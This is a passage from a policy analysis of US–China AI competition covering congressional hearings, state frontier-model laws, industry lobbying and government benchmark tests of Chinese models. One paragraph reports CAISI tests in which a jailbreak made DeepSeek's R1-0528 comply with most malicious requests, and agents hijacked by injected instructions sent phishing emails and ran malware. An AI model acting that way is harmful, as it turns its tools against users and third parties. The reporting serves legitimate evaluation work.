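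Bhargava's testimony included major caveats. He told the committee that having no guardrails could cause real harm and erode public trust. He recommended that developers test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and that they publish model cards. Asked whether such disclosures should be voluntary, he said the government could require them as long as they were minimal. His testimony therefore supports replacing state rules with a modest federal one, which the moratorium did not do.

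He also gave a rare example of an actual delay, saying that European companies in his firm's portfolio had sent regulators material for audits of three models and had waited over a year without a proper reply. He did not name the companies or the law. The AI Act's main duties for models and high-risk uses had not yet taken effect, so they probably did not cause the delay. The example still illustrates how an understaffed regulator can make even a reasonable requirement burdensome.

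### The case against the moratorium

Kak was the only witness against the ban. She wanted American companies to compete in a "race to the top" and argued that state laws helped by removing fraudulent and shoddy products that put investors off. She offered no data for this, so her claim about competition was no better supported than her opponents'. Most of her case rested on harm that had already happened. An automated system had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas, and another had wrongly accused 40,000 people in Michigan of fraud. A 14-year-old in Florida had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. If these harms justify state laws, how far China is ahead or behind matters little, unless the laws also hold back frontier developers.

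Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, answered the China argument most directly. She said the technology industry was using "the specter of competition from China" to justify "a full deregulatory agenda", and she called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. She argued that research funding, skilled immigration and lenient bankruptcy laws did more to explain America's success. Bhargava agreed that many factors had held Europe back, but insisted that too much regulation was one of them. Trahan accepted that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers.

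Her main objection was to banning state AI laws before Congress had passed its own. Congress had failed for years to pass a privacy law, and she thought the ban would give it one more reason not to act. Obernolte cited the same failure as a reason to stop the states first. He said that states with privacy laws had become attached to them and were now the main opponents of a federal one, and that Congress had to act before the same thing happened with AI. Both predictions are plausible, and neither depends on how good DeepSeek's models are.

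### Clark's tests of R1, 25 June

By the time the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held its hearing on AI, the House had passed the budget bill with the moratorium in it, and the Senate was debating its own version. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because "we have to get safety right".

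*Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) contains the most detailed evidence about R1 from any witness in these four hearings. Anthropic had tested the original model and a May update, R1-0528, on skills that matter for national security. It judged that both were about six months behind the American frontier when they were released.

| Anthropic's test | R1, January 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | Anthropic's own models |
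|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up when asked to make another model's training faster | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (October 2024); 200% (May 2025) |
| Score out of 100 on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens | About 17 | About 22 | About 50 (February 2025); over 80 (May 2025) |
| Refusals on 24 questions about biological weapons that experts rated as concerning | Not reported | 4 | 13 and 12 (two models, May 2025) |

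The updated R1 was much better at hacking challenges than the original, though still worse than Claude Sonnet 4. But the R1 models outscored Anthropic's latest on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons.

Clark argued that Chinese models carried the same risks as American ones without the same safeguards. The refusal figures support him, though the difference was smaller than some members thought. Representative Haley Stevens wrote in a follow-up question that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, but the Claude models refused only about half of them, according to Clark's figures. The test was also small, and Anthropic was evaluating a competitor.

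Clark's results mostly count against the argument, which people sometimes make, that American safeguards are futile because DeepSeek's R1 will answer what Claude refuses. On the pathogen tests R1-0528 scored about 22 and Claude Sonnet 4 over 80, so someone who switched to DeepSeek would usually have got much weaker help. The hardest weapons questions were an exception, which is a reason to check each dangerous skill separately instead of relying on an overall ranking.

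Clark asked Congress for stronger export controls, more government testing capacity at CAISI, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. His evidence is a good argument for testing. Some public tests had suggested that the updated R1 was close to the frontier, and Anthropic's private tests showed that it was not, so a government that relied on the public scores would have been misled. Testing can warn the government and give it time to prepare, but it cannot make a model refuse a question or recall weights that people have already downloaded.

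The case for export controls also assumes that a shortage of chips is what keeps DeepSeek behind. Clark defended this assumption in written answers submitted in September, with decent evidence about one company. He wrote in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) that DeepSeek's founder had said the company was short of computing power, and that its next model was reportedly late after failed attempts to train it on Chinese-made chips.

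He also wrote that R1 had "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to 6. The 18-month figure is hard to reconcile with an estimate by Dario Amodei, his chief executive, who put V3, released a month before R1, only seven to ten months behind. According to Anthropic's tests, R1-0528 was also about six months behind in most areas, so the lead had not widened again by May. The tests Clark reported covered only DeepSeek, so they could not show how close other Chinese developers were.

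Clark's answers on testing and licensing were cautious. Stevens asked whether Congress should consider "guardrails or licensing structures" for open models, on the grounds that DeepSeek had adapted R1 from American models such as Meta's Llama. Clark did not correct her, although DeepSeek had built R1 on its own V3, and he did not take up the idea of licensing. He repeated that the government should be able to test any frontier model, "foreign or domestic, open or proprietary". Elsewhere he proposed testing models from authoritarian countries before people used them widely, but a Chinese company such as DeepSeek can publish its weights without US approval.

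Clark's prepared testimony asked for no binding duty on American developers, and he described Anthropic's own testing agreement with the government as voluntary. Under questioning, he and another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, went a little further. Both thought modest federal rules would help America compete in the long run, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Without such rules, Clark said, an accident would lead to "really, really extreme overregulation". Beall gave the example of nuclear power, which he thought America lacked largely because regulators had overreacted. Both were assuming that early rules would prevent accidents or calm the public after one, which neither could prove. But someone who wants to beat China could still coherently support a safety rule for this reason.

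Thomas Mahnken, who leads a defence think tank, worried more that America would "tie ourselves in knots" over safety. He suspected that China was having "no parallel conversation" about the risks, but China's existing rules for chatbots show that its government was worried about at least some harms from AI, mainly political ones. Even if he was right about China, his fear was a reason to avoid only slow rules.

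### The 99–1 vote

The Senate considered the budget bill under a procedure that lets a simple majority pass measures on taxes and spending, but not ordinary regulation. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about children's safety online and about her state's law protecting musicians' voices and likenesses. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws of this kind, but she then withdrew her support and proposed removing the ban. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

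The 99 senators who voted to remove the ban had not all rejected the argument about China. Cruz joined them once the compromise had collapsed, but he still believed that state regulation could make America lose the race. Fear of losing to China had not been enough to keep the ban's supporters together. The objections that defeated it were mostly about children, artists and consumers, and about suspending state laws when Congress had nothing to replace them with. A ban limited to rules on frontier models, with a federal rule to replace them, would have avoided many of those objections and addressed much more directly the problem that people said DeepSeek had revealed.

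## Lobbying disclosures and the campaign against state laws, August 2025–June 2026

The Senate's 99–1 vote left states free to regulate AI, and California and New York both passed laws on frontier models before the end of the year. Companies that wanted Congress to override such laws kept lobbying, and federal law required them to report it every quarter. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic did not name DeepSeek or any other foreign model in the reports described below. They made the argument about China elsewhere, mostly in letters, interviews and campaign statements.

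### What a lobbying report contains

A company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). Its quarterly reports must list the issues it lobbied on, the bodies it contacted, its lobbyists' names and its spending to the nearest $10,000. Under the statute, reprinted in Justia's *Sec. 1604*, the reports must also disclose the interests of any "foreign entity", but that term means a foreign owner, funder or affiliate of the client, so a rival like DeepSeek would not appear there.

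According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*, the instructions for the form, companies should be specific and identify the sections of a bill that interest them, or give "detailed descriptions of lobbying efforts" if there is no bill. A company can follow these instructions fully without disclosing its arguments or the names of the officials it met.

The reports also leave out several kinds of communication in which companies do give reasons. The law covers only contacts with federal officials, so a letter asking California's governor to change a bill does not count. It also excludes testimony to a congressional committee and replies to public requests for comment.

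### What five companies reported

Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, calculated that eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The annual totals below for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI come from that count, as summarised in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Most of the other figures come from three Axios articles on lobbying filings: *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

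| Company | Federal lobbying | Examples of what it listed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million in 2025; $13.1 million in the first half of 2026 | "China", as a trade issue; the 2025 budget bill; children's online safety |
| Nvidia | Almost $5 million in 2025; $1.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 | Three bills on chips and remote access to them |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million in 2025; over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026 | Export controls; distillation; AI legislation and standards |
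| OpenAI | Just under $3 million in 2025; $2.2 million in the first half of 2026 | "Artificial intelligence"; copyright; cybersecurity |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025; $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026 | Open-source AI; digital assets; the annual defence bill |

OpenAI disclosed the least about its aims. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and describes the issues in a few general words, such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", without naming a bill. OpenAI reported contacting the White House in the same quarter that President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but the report doesn't show whether they discussed state laws.

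Meta's *Lobbying Report* (2025), for April to June, includes the single word "China" in a list of trade issues, alongside export controls. Meta listed the budget bill separately, among its computer-industry issues. That bill contained the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, so Meta may well have lobbied on the ban. But the bill ran to hundreds of pages, and Meta did not specify a section.

Nvidia and Anthropic were more specific, and their specific entries about China mostly concern chips. Nvidia (2026) listed the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act in its report for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic (2026) also listed the AI OVERWATCH Act that quarter, for "matters related to export controls and model distillation". That bill would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China. The two companies' entries for it look much the same,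 although Anthropic has publicly called for tighter controls on such sales and Nvidia has argued against them.

Anthropic's lobbying disclosures come closest to citing a foreign model when they mention distillation. In February 2026, the company publicly accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of distilling its models. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists distillation again, along with more than a dozen bills, but does not name those developers.

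One organisation, the national security lobbying group FDD Action (2025), did name DeepSeek in a filing. It reported in the first quarter of 2025 that it had worked on the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). Members of both parties introduced the bill on 7 February, less than three weeks after R1's release. It would restrict the Chinese product without changing American developers' duties.

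Searching the filings for "DeepSeek" would badly understate how often lobbyists brought it up, and counting mentions of "artificial intelligence" would overstate it. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists reported working on AI in 2025, but that count included lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles.

Spending is also a poor measure of influence. The Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen* puts Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying spending in early 2026 at $660,000, which was less than a tenth of Meta's total for the same quarter. Yet White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly called the firm first when considering a move on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

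### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom while California's legislature was considering SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047. OpenAI asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or had a testing agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. It also asked Newsom to imagine trying to win the Space Race with state rules slowing California's aerospace industry.

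OpenAI's request to avoid duplicate work was reasonable. When a company has already documented its safety tests for the EU, neither it nor the public gains much from documenting them again in another format for California. The Space Race comparison was about losing to a rival, but the request would be just as reasonable if no Chinese company had ever trained a good model.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new frontier model. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law protects employees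 who report serious risks. It does not require an outside audit or official approval and, unlike SB 1047, it does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist, said the law had some thoughtful provisions but mistakenly regulated how companies develop AI, which could squeeze out start-ups. The revenue threshold largely addresses that concern, since a start-up with $500 million in revenue can afford to hire someone to write the report. His argument about the precedent is stronger, because if fifty states passed different laws, some would probably set lower thresholds.

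Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. A week later its executives were in Washington asking for both export controls and national transparency rules, as Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025) reported. Anthropic was as worried about China as any of the law's critics, but it still wanted binding rules for American developers.

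New York's legislature had passed its own frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, who had attacked SB 1047 the year before, said the RAISE Act would hurt America "at a time when our adversaries are racing ahead", but did not name a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The law takes effect in 2027 and will give developers in New York 72 hours to report a safety incident.

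The amendments weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier models. A developer that already publishes a safety plan for California can use most of it in New York. It must still meet two reporting deadlines and deal with two enforcement agencies, but this extra work is hardly enough to put it months behind DeepSeek.

### Leading the Future

Lobbying reports do not cover the industry's largest political spending. On 25 August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. The network is built around a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates. Other early backers included OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the search company Perplexity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political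 Push* (2025).

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm, had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the two men had given another $25 million. Their $50 million was nearly twice what Meta, the biggest spender in Issue One's count, spent on federal lobbying in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

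The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In November, its leaders called the act an example of state laws that would slow American progress and "open the door for China" to win. They did not explain how requiring incident reports or published safety plans would do that. That month, the network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million campaign for a single national policy.

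The advertising aimed at voters in Bores's district was different. One early advertisement attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company with immigration enforcement contracts, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers. Immigration matters a great deal to Democratic voters in Manhattan, and the network's strategists presumably thought it would sway more voters than China or AI rules. The advertisement and the statement about China served the same campaign, but the statement is therefore better evidence of why the donors opposed the RAISE Act.

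### Huang's prediction

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* on 5 November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race." He blamed Western cynicism and contrasted China's energy subsidies with the prospect of fifty new sets of American state rules. Later that day Nvidia published a softer statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America could win by racing ahead and winning over developers worldwide.

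The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because a country that is nanoseconds behind could still win. But Huang was predicting the result of a race from the costs each side faces, and he did not cite a particular Chinese model as proof. His point about energy is strong, because training and running models takes enormous amounts of electricity. But it has nothing to do with safety rules, since repealing SB 53 would not increase the electricity supply.

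He was comparing AI laws that the states might pass with a simplified picture of China, which had binding AI rules of its own. He also had a commercial reason to stress China's strength, since it makes sense to let Nvidia sell chips to Chinese developers if they will succeed with or without American ones. A month later Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). Republican leaders' attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill also failed.

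### The December order and the federal proposals

With Congress unwilling, President Trump acted on his own. On 8 December he wrote that America was "beating ALL COUNTRIES at this point in the race", but that this would not last if fifty states were involved in rules and approvals. He also wrote that a company could not be expected to get fifty approvals every time it wanted to do something, though neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to get approval.

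Three days later Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked David Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a bill that would preempt state laws that conflicted with federal policy. The bill was supposed to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI.

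Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories during first year* objected to Sacks's role because filings showed that he and his firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. These investments are a reason to check his claims carefully, though they don't make his claims false.

Trump wrote in the order that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it. The order does not mention DeepSeek or name China. The only state law he criticised by name was Colorado's, which is not a safety rule. His other reasons for acting were that fifty different regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders.

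In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development is an interstate activity with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. It based its argument on the need to win the AI race and did not cite any foreign model. The same week, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released a draft bill that would combine preemption of state laws with a federal duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm.

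Of the official texts, only the bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices was a response to a named foreign model. The texts aimed at state laws relied on a general claim of "a race with adversaries." The argument about DeepSeek's R1 could be tested by measuring the model, but the race claim is harder to check because it would be just as good a reason for preemption whether the lead were three months or three years.

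### The case for one standard without China

Much of the industry's case against state laws does not involve foreign rivals. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation because a patchwork of laws would make compliance difficult. The Revolving Door Project quotes Andreessen as saying, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer."

The reasoning is quite strong. Each new law adds a fixed cost that burdens small companies most, as Habeck had argued in Europe. If the laws all address the same risk, most of the extra compliance work makes nobody safer.

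In December 2025, Sacks also argued that AI development is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, because a developer may design a model in one state, train it in another and run it in a third for customers everywhere. A related argument is about democracy. Few developers will build a separate model for California, so a California law can in practice decide what people in Ohio use, although Ohioans did not vote for the legislators who wrote it.

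All of this would be true even if China had no AI industry. These arguments support having one rule, but not any particular level of strictness. A federal copy of SB 53 would end the patchwork, but it wouldn't address the concern that SB 53's duties are themselves slowing America down.

A useful question for supporters of preemption is whether they would accept a federal copy of the state law. Anthropic presumably would, since it endorsed the state version and asked the federal government for national transparency rules. The White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard and no new regulator, which suggests that it objected to the burden as well as to the number of laws. Supporters who object to the burden have to show that the duties cause real delay, and they need a claim about competition to explain why the delay matters so much.

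Supporters of state laws could still object to removing the states' rules before Congress had passed its own, as Trahan had done over the 2025 moratorium.

### Sacks's warning, June 2026

On 8 June 2026 Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, warned on Fox Business that the United States could lose the AI race to China through overregulation. He said America was only six to nine months ahead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). About five weeks later he would cite Kimi K3, but here he estimated the size of the lead, which can be compared with the delay a rule causes.

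If a reporting duty delayed every American release by two weeks, the lead would shrink by two weeks in total, because the delays would not add up from one model to the next. A lead of six to nine months would become five and a half to eight and a half. A rule that slowed research itself would be more serious, because the loss would accumulate. If American progress became 5 percent slower while China's stayed the same, America would lose about 0.6 months of its lead each year and all of it in ten to fifteen years. At 25 percent slower, the lead would be gone in two or three years. Sacks's warning is therefore plausible for a rule that seriously disrupts research, but not for one that requires a published plan and an incident report.

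The federal government did disrupt AI developers that same month. Axios reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to its models going offline, and that the government also delayed OpenAI's latest model. Anyone worried about losing months had more reason to worry about those decisions than about SB 53.

Sacks's own estimates also make it hard to blame the states. In June 2025 he said that China was perhaps three to six months behind, and a year later he said six to nine months. If both estimates were right, the American lead grew during the year in which California and New York passed their laws. However, both were rough figures from public remarks, and SB 53 had been in force for only five months when he gave the second.

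## Government tests of Chinese models, September 2025–May 2026

On 1 May 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. In June, Sacks gave a similar estimate of six to nine months. CAISI had also tested DeepSeek's earlier models and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in 2025. These evaluations are a better check on what witnesses and companies said that year than the leaderboards many of them relied on, though the results depend heavily on which tests CAISI chose.

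### DeepSeek's models, September 2025

CAISI published its results for DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It ran all seven on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Some were public, and others were private tests CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

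The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. DeepSeek had released V3.1 two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, so this was a fair comparison of what the two countries could offer that summer. The results for R1 are weaker evidence of the American lead, because R1 was more than six months older than GPT-5.

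CAISI also tested the models' safeguards with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI then set the models up as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email, and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed these instructions 12 times as often as agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

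R1-0528 was more compliant than the American models but generally less capable, as in the tests Jack Clark had reported in June. It solved 35.5 percent of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

The evaluation contradicted the impression of DeepSeek's costs that R1 had left in January. One American model cost an average of 35 percent less than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's low price per token had attracted most of the attention, but the cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model needs.

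Despite these results, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. No American safety rule for frontier models was in force during those months, so such rules cannot explain the increase.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, the day after Nvidia's Jensen Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind America". CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American ones. These are some of the scores, in percent, with the month each developer released its model:

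| Test | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Opus 4 (May 2025) | R1 (Jan 2025) | V3.1 (Aug 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
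| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5, then three months old, in this mathematics contest but lost to it in another. It scored more than ten points below Opus 4, then almost six months old, at fixing software. A speaker could therefore use the same model to argue that China was level or that it was at least half a year behind, depending on the test. The general knowledge scores are of little use for either argument because all five models are within three points of each other.

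CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The unchanged Cybench score fits that description, but the score on a second hacking test, CVE-Bench, rose from 36.7 to 50.5 percent. CAISI thought the release mattered more as a sign that several Chinese companies could now build models at this level.

Few people used the model at first. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. So the best Chinese model of late 2025 was spreading far more slowly than a weaker one had in January, which weakens the argument that a strong release proves a market has been lost.

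### How CAISI arrived at eight months

DeepSeek published V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI ran it on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed it on a scale with 34 other models. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to work out how able students are and how hard exam questions are from the same set of answers. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

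*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), it has a 50 percent chance of solving the task. The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing, are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

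CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like the one for chess ratings. A 400-point difference on this scale corresponds to a tenfold change in the odds, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report that explains the method more fully. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1260. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's.

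Having fourteen times the odds of solving a task is a smaller advantage than solving fourteen times as many tasks. If V4 has a 10 percent chance at a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 about 61 percent. If V4 has a 50 percent chance, GPT-5.5 has 93 percent, and if V4 has 90 percent, GPT-5.5 has 99 percent. The gap nearly disappears on easy tasks, so a test that is easy for both models cannot reveal the difference in their abilities.

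To convert the score into months, CAISI looked for the American model that performed about as well as V4. That was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew trend lines through each country's successive best models, and the American line tended to be about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

These are the scores behind the result, in percent except for the last row:

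| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 (estimated) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | No score | 63 | 79 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
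| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| Overall score, with 95% margin | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

Most of these percentages are much closer together than a 14-fold difference in odds would suggest. One reason is that an average hides the tasks where the models differ. Suppose V4 has a 99 percent chance of solving each task in half of a test and a 1 percent chance on each of the rest, for an average score of 50 percent. A model with 14 times the odds on every task would score only about 56 percent, because it could barely improve on the easy half and would still fail most of the hard half.

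The method gives each model a single ability score across all kinds of task, but V4 was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in mathematics and well behind it in hacking. The eight-month figure is therefore an average over fields, which limits its use for policy because a safety rule usually concerns only one field.

### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's own test results make V4 look much closer to the frontier. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4 had the best scores on two tests of competitive programming, and it scored 80.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 80.8 percent for Opus 4.6. CAISI concluded that, on DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

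DeepSeek wrote that V4's reasoning trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", not two. In DeepSeek's table, V4 scored well below Gemini on some tests, including one of factual recall (57.9 percent against 75.6) and Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems (38.3 percent against 60.9). Citing the report as proof that China has drawn level therefore goes beyond what DeepSeek claimed.

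The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. Both organisations ran GPQA-Diamond and got almost the same score for V4. CAISI's lower estimate came mainly from the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek had included. Brand and Lambert (2026) attributed the large gap to these three tests in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter about open models. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six tests in CAISI's table and lost on two. A lag calculated from those six alone would probably be close to two months.

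The three tests also accounted for about half the weight of V4's result. CAISI weighted its five fields equally. The hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test of V4 in their field, and PortBench made up half of the software engineering field. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of the calculation in its July 2026 report.

Still, there are good reasons to give these tests a lot of weight. PortBench is private and ARC-AGI-2's questions are only partly exposed, so developers can't easily train a model specifically for them. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimated the gap between open and closed models by nearly a factor of two.

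Brand and Lambert complained more specifically that CAISI had estimated the hacking result from a subset of the challenges, which CAISI disclosed in a note to its table. Using a subset makes V4's score of 32 percent less certain than the others, although V4 would have needed more than twice that score to match GPT-5.5.

A six-week delay would use up about three-quarters of the lead if it is two months, but less than a fifth if it is eight.

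### Where V4 was level, and what it cost

V4 did best in mathematics and parts of science. It beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, and matched GPT-5.5 in one of the contests. But the contests are for secondary-school students, and the leading models now solve nearly every problem. On Apex, where the problems are hard enough to separate the models, V4 scored well below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to DeepSeek's own figures.

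V4 also did well on price. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good and no more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI counted the full cost of tasks that both models had solved, which is fairer than comparing prices per token.

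In September 2025 the American model was cheaper, but within seven months the Chinese model was. A claim about which country's AI is cheaper therefore needs a date and the names of the two models compared. V4's lower cost could win customers even if the model stayed eight months behind in capability, since many businesses do not need the most capable model.

### Estimates from outside the US government

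Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four months to fourteen and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

In a second analysis, covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the American frontier models do not. The average gap was four months when Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if the older closed model was not statistically significantly better. The gap grew to six months when the open model had to score higher.

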